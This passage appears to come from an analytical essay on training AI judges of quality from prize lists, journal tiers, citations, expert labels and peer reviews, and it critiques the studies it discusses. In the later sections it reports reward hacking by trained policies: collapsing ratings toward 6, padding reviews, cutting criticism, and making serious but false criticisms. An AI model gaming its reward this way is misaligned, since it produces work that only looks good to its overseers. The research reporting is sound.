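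Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, extended the comparison to 66 ceremonies and 15 lists. On average, the winner appears on 3.94 lists, the best-placed nominee on 6.28, and the best-placed film of the year, nominated or not, on 8.10. They suggest that juries should honour about five nominees equally instead of choosing a winner.

This comparison is unfair to the Academy because the best-placed nominee is chosen with hindsight and can be the winner itself, so its average could never be lower than the winner's. A fairer test is how often the Academy picked the nominee that later did best. In 54 of the ceremonies in Ginsburgh and Weyers' data, one nominee later did better than all the others. The Academy chose that nominee 26 times, which is slightly less than half the time but more than twice the roughly 10 times expected by chance.

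Their shortlists were more informative. In roughly 40 of the 66 ceremonies, the nominees included that year's film that now appears on the most lists, although studios release hundreds of films a year. *Vertigo*, which is on all 15 lists, was not nominated.

Booker Prize judges did worse at choosing between finalists. For prizes awarded from 1969 to 1982, Ginsburgh counted the editions of each winning and shortlisted novel published 11 to 20 years after the prize. Only three of the 14 winners had more editions than every other book on their shortlist, and another two tied for first. With four to six books on most shortlists, choosing winners at random would also have produced about three such winners. The sample is small, and the number of editions is a crude measure of a novel's quality.

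If these results are typical, a trainer should build most pairs by matching a nominated work with a non-nominated one, and give little weight to which finalist won. Many juries publish only the shortlist, so pairs that include non-nominated works are often harder to build.

Ginsburgh sees no particular reason why critics in the 1990s would be swayed by awards that were 20 to 50 years old. The piano competition makes this assumption doubtful, since a ranking can affect a whole career. A film that won an Oscar was also easier to see for decades afterwards. If the award did improve a film's later reputation, the voters had less foresight than these figures suggest, for both winners and shortlists.

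All of the lists date from about the same time, so they may reflect the taste of the 1990s more than a permanent standard. Ginsburgh and Weyers' earlier study of Italian Renaissance painters, *Persistence and Fashion in Art*, traced reputations over a longer period, from Giorgio Vasari's biographies of the 1550s to modern art historians. Some painters kept their standing throughout, while others rose or fell.

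### Durable convention

Hume would count five centuries of admiration as strong evidence of quality, but a convention can also last a long time. For *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) collected nineteenth- and early twentieth-century volumes of poetry that prestigious magazines had reviewed, and a comparison group of obscure ones. They trained a simple statistical model to tell the two groups apart using only word frequencies, and it was right nearly 80% of the time. Models trained on one part of the period did almost as well on other parts, so the standards behind the magazines' choices must have changed slowly.

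This result is encouraging for training a judge on old verdicts and using it on new work, but it doesn't show that the magazines chose good poetry. Reviewers can attack the books they discuss, and word counts may reflect a poet's education and subject as well as skill. The magazines also drew their editors and readers from much the same educated class throughout, and Bourdieu would expect such a group's taste to be stable.

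Science has clearer examples of lasting error. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about half a century after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, until evidence from the ocean floor changed their minds. A judge trained on geology reviews from 1920 and tested on reviews from 1950 would have passed while being wrong about one of the most important ideas in the field.

A change of opinion also doesn't prove that the earlier or later verdict was mere fashion. Samuel Johnson, the leading English critic of the eighteenth century, had serious doubts about the poetry of John Donne, whom twentieth-century critics ranked among the great English poets. Taste may simply have shifted, or the later critics may have learned to notice something Johnson missed. A verdict can also survive while the reasons for it change. Filippo Lippi's clients cared about the price of the colours, and people who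 admire the same paintings today usually have other reasons. If an AI judge is trained only on the verdicts, its training data doesn't show which reasons it should learn.

If a judge trained on one decade's verdicts fails on the next decade's, the standards have probably changed. If it succeeds, the trainer still doesn't know whether the shared standard is quality or convention. The trainer could learn more by giving the stories, without names or prizes attached, to editors from another country or literary tradition who did not inherit that standard, and seeing whether they reach the same verdicts.

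A trainer who suspects that editors reward ornate prose because it signals education could commission a plain and an ornate version of the same story and show both to editors from different backgrounds. If only editors from one background prefer the ornate version, the preference is probably a convention of that group. This is less likely if editors from very different backgrounds prefer it.

A further test builds on Hume's observation that many people who would not notice a fine passage by themselves can enjoy it once someone points it out. The trainer could show the outside editors the original editors' reasons, again without names, and ask them to reread the story. If the original verdicts track quality, the outside editors should change their minds more often after reading the real reasons than after reading equally confident reasons written for a different verdict. Without that comparison,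 any change could just be conformity, as with the medical reviewers who moved their scores towards made-up ones.

Some disagreements will remain after all of this. Hume thinks a reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and that no standard can decide between such preferences. If two groups of competent editors still disagree after reading each other's reasons, a trainer can train a separate judge for each group and let the developer choose between them.

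## Training a judge on publication decisions and citations

Training a judge requires thousands of labelled examples. Citations and decisions about where papers are published both provide labels at that scale. In 2026 two groups trained language models on these labels and reported that the models had learned scientific taste. Both models clearly learned to predict their labels, but it is harder to say how much of what they learned concerns the quality of research.

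### Predicting a journal's rank from an idea

Gong and colleagues worked in eight social sciences. In each field, experts sorted journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and every paper had the same tier as the journal that published it. In economics, the exceptional tier contains the five journals that economists generally regard as the best.

A language model condensed each paper into a "pitch" of 120 to 150 words, covering the research question, the theory behind it and the contribution the authors claimed. The pitches omitted results, names and journals. Gong and colleagues say they also omitted methods, but the two sample pitches in the supplement describe study designs, including an experiment on how employers view job applicants who play video games, so the judges could see a little of how the research was done.

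For each field, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three fairly small models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches, with the tier as the only training label. They tested the models on papers published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
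| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Choosing the best model after seeing the test results slightly inflates the scores in both columns, but the gaps between the columns are much too large for that to matter. All 24 fine-tuned models did better than the same models without fine-tuning.

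In management, the researchers also had 48 journal editors and editorial board members rate eight pitches each. Individually, they chose the right tier 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. The majority vote of 174 junior researchers was about as accurate, at 40.8%. Eleven leading AI models, prompted with criteria that experts had helped write, averaged 31.1%.

A model small enough to run on a good laptop beat a panel of editors by 17.6 percentage points, but the comparison is not quite fair to the editors. The researchers asked them to rate the quality of each idea but scored them on which journal had published the paper. An editor who correctly rated an idea as dull was marked wrong if a top journal had published it. The fine-tuned models had also trained on 4,479 labeled examples, while the editors had seen none.

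The majority vote also discards much of what the editors knew. Their kappa was only 0.047, but kappa counts a disagreement between "exceptional" and "strong" the same as one between "exceptional" and "limited". Krippendorff's alpha can give less weight to smaller disagreements, and by that measure their agreement was 0.307, close to the usual figure for journal referees. The editors roughly agreed on which ideas were better, but they drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

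If 0.307 is treated as the reliability of one editor, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.59 for the average of the 3.2 ratings that a typical pitch received. A vote among three people choosing from four labels uses that information poorly. The researchers left out 31 of the 120 pitches because the vote was tied. A fairer test would rank all the pitches by average rating and label the top quarter exceptional, the next quarter strong, and so on.

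### Ordering ideas and placing the boundaries

The leading AI models had the same trouble with boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never rated a pitch "limited". A model that sorts pitches this way can score close to 25% even if it can distinguish better pitches from worse ones fairly well.

Gong and colleagues' own results show that this happened. They gave several models 300 pairs of management pitches from different tiers and asked which pitch in each pair was better, so that the boundaries no longer mattered:

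| Model | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on management papers | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 76.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.0% |

By a rough calculation, about 15 of the 24 points between the two models on the four-tier task come from GPT-5.2's poorly placed boundaries, and about 9 from its worse ordering. The calculation assumes that the tiers are evenly spaced, that a judge's assessment of each pitch contains a normally distributed error, and that the judge puts the boundaries in the best places. A judge that orders 78.7% of these pairs correctly, as GPT-5.2 did, should then put about 46% of pitches in the right tier. GPT-5.2 got 31.0%, about 15 points less. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 should get about 53%, and it got 55.0%.

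For a reward, the ordering matters because GRPO uses only the differences between scores. Training on the record raised the same model's accuracy at ordering pairs from 76.0% to 84.3%. That removes about a third of its errors, which is worthwhile but a much smaller gain than the four-tier scores suggest. The fine-tuned model was also less accurate, at 79%, on the half of the pairs that came from neighbouring tiers, and a policy's answers to one prompt may often be closer in merit than the papers in those pairs.

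All these comparisons use models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. Gong and colleagues doubt that general progress will close the gap, because GPT-5.5 averaged only 32.4% across the eight fields, about four points more than GPT-5.2. But both scores are from the four-tier task, and they did not test GPT-5.5 on pairs.

### Recognising the journal

A judge could predict tiers without learning anything about quality. It might learn which topics and styles appear in which journals, and which label each journal's papers have. Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation because untrained models scored near chance, even though their pretraining data probably included plenty about journal rankings. They reason that if surface features revealed the tier, the untrained models would have predicted it better than chance.

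This doesn't follow, because an untrained model may recognise a paper as typical of *Ecopsychology* without knowing that the researchers put that journal in the bottom tier, and fine-tuning teaches it that. The supplement shows that models reason this way when they can. In one variant of the management test, the prompt described the tiers by well-known lists of journals, and the models often recited the journals on those lists and matched the pitch to a group of them by topic and style. Gong and colleagues excluded this variant from their main comparison for that reason. Even with those lists, the untrained models still did worse than the fine-tuned ones, which is some evidence that this kind of matching isn't enough in management.

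In other fields, guessing the tier from the topic looks easier. The bottom tier in economics includes *Agricultural Economics*, *Post-Soviet Affairs* and the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, so the topic of a pitch about museum attendance strongly suggests its tier, regardless of whether the idea is good. The economics judge's errors fit this explanation. It was right 97% of the time when it answered "fair" and 91% when it answered "limited", but only 64% when it answered "exceptional" and 48% when it answered "strong". The top two tiers contain many broad journals that publish on the same topics, so the topic is a weaker clue there.

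Psychology, the field with the highest accuracy, also has many specialised journals on its list. The *Journal of Environmental Psychology* is in the strong tier, while *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* is in the bottom one. Two of the four journals in the exceptional tier mainly publish reviews of earlier research, and a model could presumably recognise a review from its pitch. Specialised journals may well publish weaker ideas on average, but a judge that has learned to mark down the whole subject of religion will also mark down a brilliant idea about it.

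The supplement's discussion of label noise strengthens this doubt. Gong and colleagues point out that a good idea can end up in a minor journal because the researchers carried it out badly or because it reached an unsympathetic reviewer. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore get some tiers wrong. They suggest that this limit on accuracy differs between fields, and that the 55.0% in public administration reflects a low limit there rather than a poor judge.

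This explanation is hard to test because nobody has measured the ceilings. It also makes the 85.5% score in psychology hard to understand, because if execution and luck affect where a paper appears, a judge that sees only a short description of the idea should often be wrong. Gong and colleagues attribute the high score to psychology's standardised way of presenting research, but it would be explained at least as well if the judge recognised the journal.

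Two further experiments give partial evidence. In one, the researchers cut the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words, removing most of the theory and the claims about contribution. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it didn't depend heavily on the style of the full pitch. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it probably did depend heavily on that style. But the short pitches still state the topic, so neither result rules out that the models were predicting tier from topic.

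In the other experiment, judges trained only on management papers scored pitches from the seven other fields. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% and the three smaller models 32.4% to 33.3%, about the same as leading models with no such training. If the judges had learned a general sense of what makes good social science, they should have done better. Here too, misplaced boundaries between ratings may explain part of the failure, since the judges used "strong" too often and "limited" too rarely in every new field. Having the judges compare pairs of pitches would have separated this problem from an inability to tell which work is better.

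The best way to settle the question would be to leave whole journals out of the training data. If a judge trained without papers from *Leadership Quarterly* could still place that journal's papers in the correct tier, it must have learned something more general than which journal a paper resembles. A trainer could also build pairs of papers on the same narrow topic from different tiers, much as LitBench balanced its pairs for length. Gong and colleagues report neither test.

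### Confidence, old data and written reasoning

The fine-tuned models were more confident when they were right. The most confident tenth of their predictions averaged 94.6% accuracy across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues propose using the judges for triage, with people handling the uncertain cases. A reward could similarly ignore comparisons where the judge's confidence is low.

A model's confidence can rank its predictions well and still be far too high. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model in management, had an average gap of 36 percentage points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Bradley-Terry training and similar methods treat a judge's probabilities as meaningful, so a trainer should check those probabilities against results on held-out papers and correct them before using them.

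Gong and colleagues trained a judge on management papers from 2015 to 2020 to see how quickly it would go out of date. It scored 46.7% on the 2025 papers, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers, and used the label "exceptional" about 50% too often. They conclude that getting into the top journals has become harder as competition has grown, while the underlying standards have stayed much the same. If they are right, an old judge could still rank ideas well, and a reward based on comparisons would lose little. But they didn't test the old judge on pairs, and its training set was a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the drop.

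Gong and colleagues also tried training a judge to reason before it answered. The model wrote out an argument, chose a tier and received a reward based on how close its choice was to the correct one. It reached 40.3%, well below the 55.0% to 59.2% of the models fine-tuned to imitate labels. Gong and colleagues suggest that good judgment is tacit and that putting it into words makes it worse. The LitBench result seems to support this, since that judge also did worse when it wrote an explanation first.

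The design of the reward offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap. An exact match earned 1 and a neighbouring tier earned 0.3, but the model earned nothing if its argument pointed to a different tier from its answer. A model with no idea which of the four tiers is right would earn 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.325, on average by answering "exceptional". It would earn 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.40, by answering "strong", which has a neighbour on each side. The reward therefore encourages a doubtful model to choose the middle tiers, but the test gives no credit for near misses. A judge trained this way might order ideas better than its 40.3% suggests.

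### What decides where a paper appears

Even a judge that predicts journal decisions well will reflect any factors other than a paper's quality that influence those decisions. In *Merit or networks?*, Li (2026) estimated how much such factors matter in economics. The study covers 6,208 working papers that the US National Bureau of Economic Research circulated between 2010 and 2015, before journals had decided on them. A judge trained on journal tiers, like Gong and colleagues', scored a short pitch of each paper. Li compared this score with the authors' connections to journal editors and other economists, their earlier record, and a separate rating of how well they had carried out the research.

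Together these measures explain part of the variation in which papers reached a leading journal. The explained part divides up as follows:

| Input | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Execution | 37.3% |
| Authors' connections | 24.2% |
| Trained judge's score for the idea | 16.4% |
| Authors' ability, from their record | 13.9% |
| Untrained model's score for the same pitch | 8.2% |

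The two scores for the pitch together account for less than execution alone. Authors' connections account for 15.3% of the explained variation in whether a paper gets published at all, but 38.8% in whether it reaches one of the top five journals. Among papers whose ideas the judge rated only "fair", 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached the top five, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors.

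Part of that gap may be deserved. Well-connected authors may write papers whose strengths don't show in a short pitch, and Li acknowledges that editors might use connections as information about quality. The figures are also partly circular, because the judge that measures an idea's quality learned from journal tiers. If well-connected economists tend to choose certain topics, the judge will have learned to count those topics as good ideas, and Li's estimate for connections will be too low. The papers are also old and often well known, so the judge's underlying language model may have been trained on text about some of them, including where they appeared, before it was fine-tuned.

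The execution result is probably the most useful one for a trainer. Among papers with weak idea scores, strong execution raised the share that reached a leading journal from 11.8% to 48.1%. A judge that reads only pitches can't evaluate most of what accounts for that gap. Such a judge might help train a policy that proposes research questions, but it would be a poor source of reward for one that writes whole papers.

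### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) based their labels on citations instead. They collected citation counts for 2.1 million papers on the preprint site arXiv and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair if the citation gap was at least eight and at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

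Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which one has more citations. It was trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Citation counts therefore serve as the verifier, but they verify only the judge's prediction about citations.

Tong and colleagues showed each test pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score 0%. The smallest model in the experiment scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards, and much of that improvement must have come from the model no longer choosing by position.

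On 1,000 test pairs with larger citation gaps, training raised the accuracy of the best judge, based on Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, with no special training, got 81.6%. The difference is 11 pairs, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%), and the trained judge did better in physics (81.2% to 77.4%), where it had the most data. Training therefore brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one, without clearly passing it. This is still useful for a reward, because a small model takes less compute to run.

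The judge also improved by 13 points when it was trained to write out its reasoning and rewarded only for its final answer. This is evidence that putting a judgment of research into words doesn't always make it worse. Comparing pairs may suit this kind of training better than assigning tiers, because an unsure model has no safe middle answer when a comparison is scored as right or wrong.

Tong and colleagues tested what the judge had learned. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, all later than its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised which papers were famous. They also tested it on pairs of papers that shared a subfield, a publication quarter and an author on the computer science faculty list CSRankings, and on pairs whose abstracts were very similar in content. Training improved accuracy in these two tests by 8.3 to 11.8 points for both model sizes they tried. A well-known author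 or a fashionable topic therefore can't explain all of the gain, though the paired papers could still differ in their other authors and in where they appeared.

The judge did less well on biology, which its training data barely covered. On 160 pairs of biology preprints with very large citation gaps, it scored 70.6%, up from 65.0% before training, a gain of only nine pairs.

One test used reviewers' scores from ICLR instead of citations. After training, the judge picked the paper that reviewers had scored higher in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8% before. This was better than its accuracy on citations, which it was trained to predict, but the test pairs were very easy. Tong and colleagues dropped papers on which the reviewers disagreed or had little confidence, then paired papers from the top tenth of scores with papers from the bottom tenth. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

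The result shows that citations and reviews agree about which papers are very good and which are very bad. It is consistent with the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, in which scores and later citations were unrelated among accepted papers. The ICLR test provides little evidence about whether the judge can tell good papers from slightly better ones.

### Decisions against citations

Gong and colleagues argue that publication decisions make better labels than citations. An editor judges a new paper based only on the work and its authors, whereas citations arrive over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Tong and colleagues prefer citations because they reflect how a whole research community uses a paper, rather than a few people's opinion of it.

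Each side's criticism of the other's label is right. Li's results show that networks also affect publication in leading journals, so replacing citations with journal tiers doesn't remove their influence. Journal tiers also depend partly on citations. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked their experts' rankings against other evidence, including citation-impact figures, so a journal's past citations helped decide the label of every new paper in it.

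The two labels also reward different qualities. A survey of a busy field may collect hundreds of citations in a middling journal, while a paper proving a difficult theorem that few people need appears in an excellent journal and collects 15. A judge trained on citations would score the survey higher, a judge trained on journal tiers would score the theorem higher, and both could be correct about what they measure. A policy trained with the first judge might come to propose broad, convenient work on popular subjects, while one trained with the second might imitate whatever the top journals currently accept.

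Citations also take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it is ever expected to receive, but their test papers from 2025 had at most about 19 months to collect them. They acknowledge that this misses papers whose importance becomes clear late. A publication decision comes sooner, but it gives every paper in a journal the same label, even though those papers vary a great deal.

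Publication in a prestigious journal itself raises a paper's citations, so decisions and citations would partly agree even if editors chose at random. It would be better to compare the citations of papers from the same journal and year than to keep only the pairs on which decisions and citations agree. The journal's prestige then can't explain the difference, and a judge would have to learn what readers found useful among papers that had all satisfied the same editors. Similarly, pairing accepted and rejected papers from one conference removes the link between topic and journal that makes Gong and colleagues' results on decisions hard to interpret.

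Neither judge reads a whole paper, so neither can check whether the authors found what they claim in the abstract. The sample of reasoning that Tong and colleagues print is mostly about the topic, the publication date and whether citations are likely to keep coming. This is sensible for predicting citations, but a referee would want to know whether the method works. Tong and colleagues later used their judge to train a model that proposes research ideas, and that model can put any result in an abstract it invents.

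### Labels made for the purpose

A developer can ask experts the exact question the judge will have to answer, rather than rely on an existing record. Su, Zhu and colleagues did this at the investment firm Bridgewater with the AI company Thinking Machines (*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, 2026). They wanted a model to do the first sorting of the documents that reach the firm's investors each day.

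They set six tasks. In one, the model decides whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional. A report that shares had fallen after Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China counted as relevant to US markets, but a report that he insisted Greenland was his did not. In another task, the model finds where the boilerplate begins in an email.

Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged between 46% and 50% accuracy when the prompt only described each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and changed how they asked some of the questions. For news articles, they replaced a yes-or-no question with three options, so a model could mark a small company's share offering as relevant but uninteresting. Accuracy rose to between 74% and 78%.

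Su and colleagues emphasise that investors find it hard to explain their judgment, but the written instructions improved several models' accuracy by about 30 points. Much of the models' apparent lack of taste came from missing information about what the firm wanted. The same may be true of some models that scored near chance in Gong and colleagues' study, although the experts' criteria didn't help much there, perhaps because they didn't define the boundaries.

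To do better than the instructions, the team trained its own model, starting from the open model Qwen3-235B. It first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not experts, but models trained on those labels did badly. Bridgewater explains that many of the labels were wrong. Having its own investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels and ran it on the same documents. When the model's output differed from a label used in its training, either the document was difficult or the label was probably wrong, so the team sent the document to an expert.

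Having experts review only the documents on which model and label disagree is an efficient way to find careless errors, but it can miss consistent ones. If the vendors had marked every small share offering as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no expert would have seen those documents. Adding a random sample of the documents on which model and label agree would catch such errors.

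The team trained the final model with GRPO and several changes to the standard method. The most valuable change was giving the model one task at a time in rotation instead of mixing all six in each batch. The model reached 84.7% accuracy on a held-out test set, compared with 78.2% for the best untrained model. It made 30% fewer mistakes and cost less than a thirteenth as much per task. The investors had said they would need at least 80% accuracy to rely on such a system.

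The two companies have an interest in the result, since Thinking Machines sells the training service that the team used. They report only the average gain over the six tasks, even though finding where boilerplate begins takes less taste than deciding what an investor will find interesting. They also don't report how often two investors agree, so it is unclear whether 84.7% is close to the best possible score. An investor's opinion that an article matters could be wrong, just as an editor's verdict could, and nobody compared these opinions with what markets later did.

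Still, if Bridgewater's investors say an article is worth reading, that is nearly all the firm needs to know for this purpose, whereas a journal's name or a citation count is only indirect evidence that an idea is good. A research funder or a magazine could combine the two approaches by training a judge on its old decisions and running it on the same submissions. Its best editors would then reconsider the cases where the judge's verdict differs from the original decision, along with a random sample of the rest. The editors would spend most of their time on the verdicts most likely to be wrong, and they could assess quality without having to consider limited space.

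## Turning written reviews into a reward

A journal tier or citation count gives a judge one label for a whole paper, while a written review contains several criticisms, each of which can be right or wrong, serious or trivial. Two papers may both average 5 out of 10, one because its main proof has a gap and the other because it is correct but dull, and only the text of the reviews shows the difference. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found about 5.7 distinct points of feedback in a typical ICLR review, so the text also gives a trainer more to reward.

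Most experiments with this material train a policy to write reviews. Such a policy could later judge papers, for example by deducting marks for each serious fault it finds. Rewarding the policy for resembling human reviewers, the obvious way to train it, also teaches it their mistakes.

### Rewards for resembling a human review

The simplest such reward is text similarity. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, doubles its length, and divides by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose a past reviewer wrote "the gains may come from the larger training set". A policy would score 0.82 for writing "the gains may come from the larger model", which is a different criticism and may be false. It would score only 0.13 for "extra data could explain the improvement", which makes the reviewer's point in other words.

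Another option is to reward the policy for predicting the score that human reviewers gave. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, used the formula

reward = exp(−(human score − predicted score)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the prediction gets worse. If σ is 1, a prediction that is one point out earns 0.61 and one that is two points out earns 0.14. When Zeng and colleagues used only this reward and a check on formatting, the reviews stayed generic. This isn't surprising, since the number earns the reward whatever the text says.

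A policy can earn much of this reward without reading the paper. Many papers' average human ratings fall between 5 and 6. With σ set to 1, a policy that rates every paper 6 earns 0.88 on a paper whose reviewers averaged 5.5. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the supervised fine-tuning that normally came first, the policy's ratings collapsed to around 6.

The full method gave half the reward's weight to a second model's preference between the policy's review and a reference review. The policy earned 1 if its review won and 0 if it lost. This raised the reviews' analytical depth, as graded by another model, from 3.99 to 4.18 out of 5, while score matching alone left it at 3.96. But many of the reference reviews were a language model's summaries of several human reviews, and a single win or loss doesn't show which of the policy's criticisms were good.

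*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) instead rewarded features that good reviews are supposed to have. A classifier measured how much of the review consisted of criticism, examples, suggestions, praise and four other elements. A ninth term, METEOR, measured how far the review's wording overlapped with the manuscript's. One version of the reward weighted all nine terms equally. For the other, Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted the weights to 130 human comparisons between reviews, and overlap received 8.67 out of a total weight of 9. This is partly because overlap scores rarely pass 0.1 and need a large weight to affect the reward. But overlap still received 7.49 when they rescaled the terms, and criticism received almost nothing in either case.

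The policy trained with the fitted weights wrote long, repetitive reviews, and Taechoyotin and Acuna thought the equally weighted version was better. Neither reward measures whether a criticism is true. Both policies earned more than twice the reward of human reviews, but they had been trained on that reward, and no experts compared the reviews blind. Taechoyotin and Acuna's follow-up, *REM-CTX* (2026), found that criticism tended to fall during training when most of the other reward terms rose, so a policy can raise its total reward by criticising less.

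### Whether people can tell good reviews from bad

Overlap with a manuscript grows with the length of the review, so the people who made those 130 comparisons may have preferred some reviews partly because they were longer. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for instance by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. Then they randomly gave each of 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs either the original or the padded version of one review.

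The padding added no information, but it raised the average rating from 3.73 to 4.29 out of 7. The effect was largest when the evaluators rated how well the review covered what it should. A reward model trained on such ratings would teach a policy to pad.

Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 ratings of real reviews. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither rated them equal, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, roughly as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Their estimates of the sources of variation imply a reliability of about 0.34 for one outside evaluator, the same as the higher estimate for journal referees. The participants were volunteers who knew their ratings had no consequences, so they may have taken less care than usual.

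### Scoring each criticism

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) judge each point in a review separately rather than rewarding resemblance to a whole review. A point is sound if it relies on correct premises, and substantive if it raises a moderate or significant concern that one of the reviewed paper's main claims may not hold. They leave out interest and clarity, which they consider more subjective.

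The researchers collected 989 submissions to ICLR from 2020 to 2023, nearly all of which were reviewed before ChatGPT came out. They split the human reviews into separate points and, since human reviewers miss things, had GPT-5.2 write more. This produced 23,215 points, 62.4% of them human-written. GPT-5.4 labelled 27.1% of the points as sound and substantive, 27.9% as sound but not substantive, and 45.0% as not sound, including 19.1% it was uncertain about.

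Human reviewers did badly on these labels. They wrote 81.1% of the unsound points and 27.2% of the sound and substantive ones. That works out to about 58% of the human points being unsound and 12% being both sound and substantive, compared with 23% and 52% of GPT-5.2's points. A policy that faithfully imitated the human reviews would make more unsound criticisms than sound ones.

This gap may be overstated. GPT-5.4 was grading points written by GPT-5.2, a closely related model, and GPT-5.2 was instructed to concentrate on the paper's main contributions, while human reviewers also raise minor matters. An expert may also draw on knowledge of the field that GPT-5.4 can't confirm. To check the labels, three researchers independently graded 226 points from seven papers. Their judgments of whether a point was both sound and substantive had an average correlation of 0.62 with GPT-5.4's and 0.60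 with each other's. GPT-5.4's labels are therefore about as good as one expert's, but this check doesn't rule out that it was more lenient towards machine-written points.

The reward combines two measures. Precision is the share of the policy's points that are sound and substantive. Recall is the share of the known sound and substantive points about the paper, called reference points, that the policy's review covers. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

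F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a paper has four reference points and the policy writes a review with five points:

| Point in the policy's review | Sound and substantive? | Matches a reference point? |
|---|---|---|
| The test data overlap with the training data | Yes | Yes |
| The main comparison uses a badly tuned rival method | Yes | Yes |
| The proof fails for small samples | Yes | No |
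| One figure omits its error bars | No, too minor | No |
| The method was tested on only one dataset (there were three) | No, false | No |

Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.55. If the policy deletes the last two points, precision rises to 1 and F1 to 0.67. If it keeps only the first point, recall drops to 0.25 and F1 to 0.40. The proof criticism counts towards precision although no earlier reviewer made it, so the policy can be rewarded for raising a new problem. But the formula doesn't penalize repetition, so replacing the last two points with rewordings of the first also raises F1 to 0.67.

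Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the sound and substantive points and then trained it with GRPO, using the F1 score of each complete review as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same model with imitation rewards, and they tested all versions on 100 other ICLR papers. The percentages are averages over papers, so the F1 column can't be calculated from the other two.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
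|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Preference over human-written points | 24.9 | 34.2 | 23.7 |
| Text similarity to the reference points | 24.8 | 35.2 | 23.7 |
| F1 reward (PaperCritic) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |

PaperCritic has an advantage here, because the test measures the same thing as its reward. It also wrote reviews about two and a half times as long as those of the imitation-trained models. A point matches a reference only if it is at least as specific, so longer points may help recall. Still, the text-similarity result shows that filtering the reference points doesn't help much if the reward measures only similar wording. That reward used only points that GPT-5.4 had labelled sound and substantive, yet the policy made unsound or minor criticisms about three-quarters of the time.

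Among much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 39.3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1. Opus 5 covered far more of the reference points (73.8%), but only 29.3% of its own points were sound and substantive. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be due to chance. Seven researchers also each compared the two models' reviews of a different paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If they had chosen at random, five or more would have picked PaperCritic's 23% of the time.

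Ryu and colleagues also tried a finer reward, in which the policy wrote one point at a time and received a separate reward for each. This policy scored only 37.1, so splitting the reward further didn't help. A larger policy with 8 billion parameters did worse than the small one, at 34.9. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be luck.

### Coverage and truth

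Ryu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No credit for coverage | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check that points are substantive | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Precision counts only points that match a reference | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
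| Soundness checked by a weaker model | 20.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |

Without the soundness check, the policy still earned credit for covering known concerns and for raising serious ones. Its recall barely changed, but its precision fell to 13.1%, below the 23.0% it had before reinforcement learning, because it had learned to produce serious criticisms that were usually false. When the reward gave no credit for coverage, the policy gained nothing by raising more than a few safe points, and it missed nine-tenths of the known concerns.

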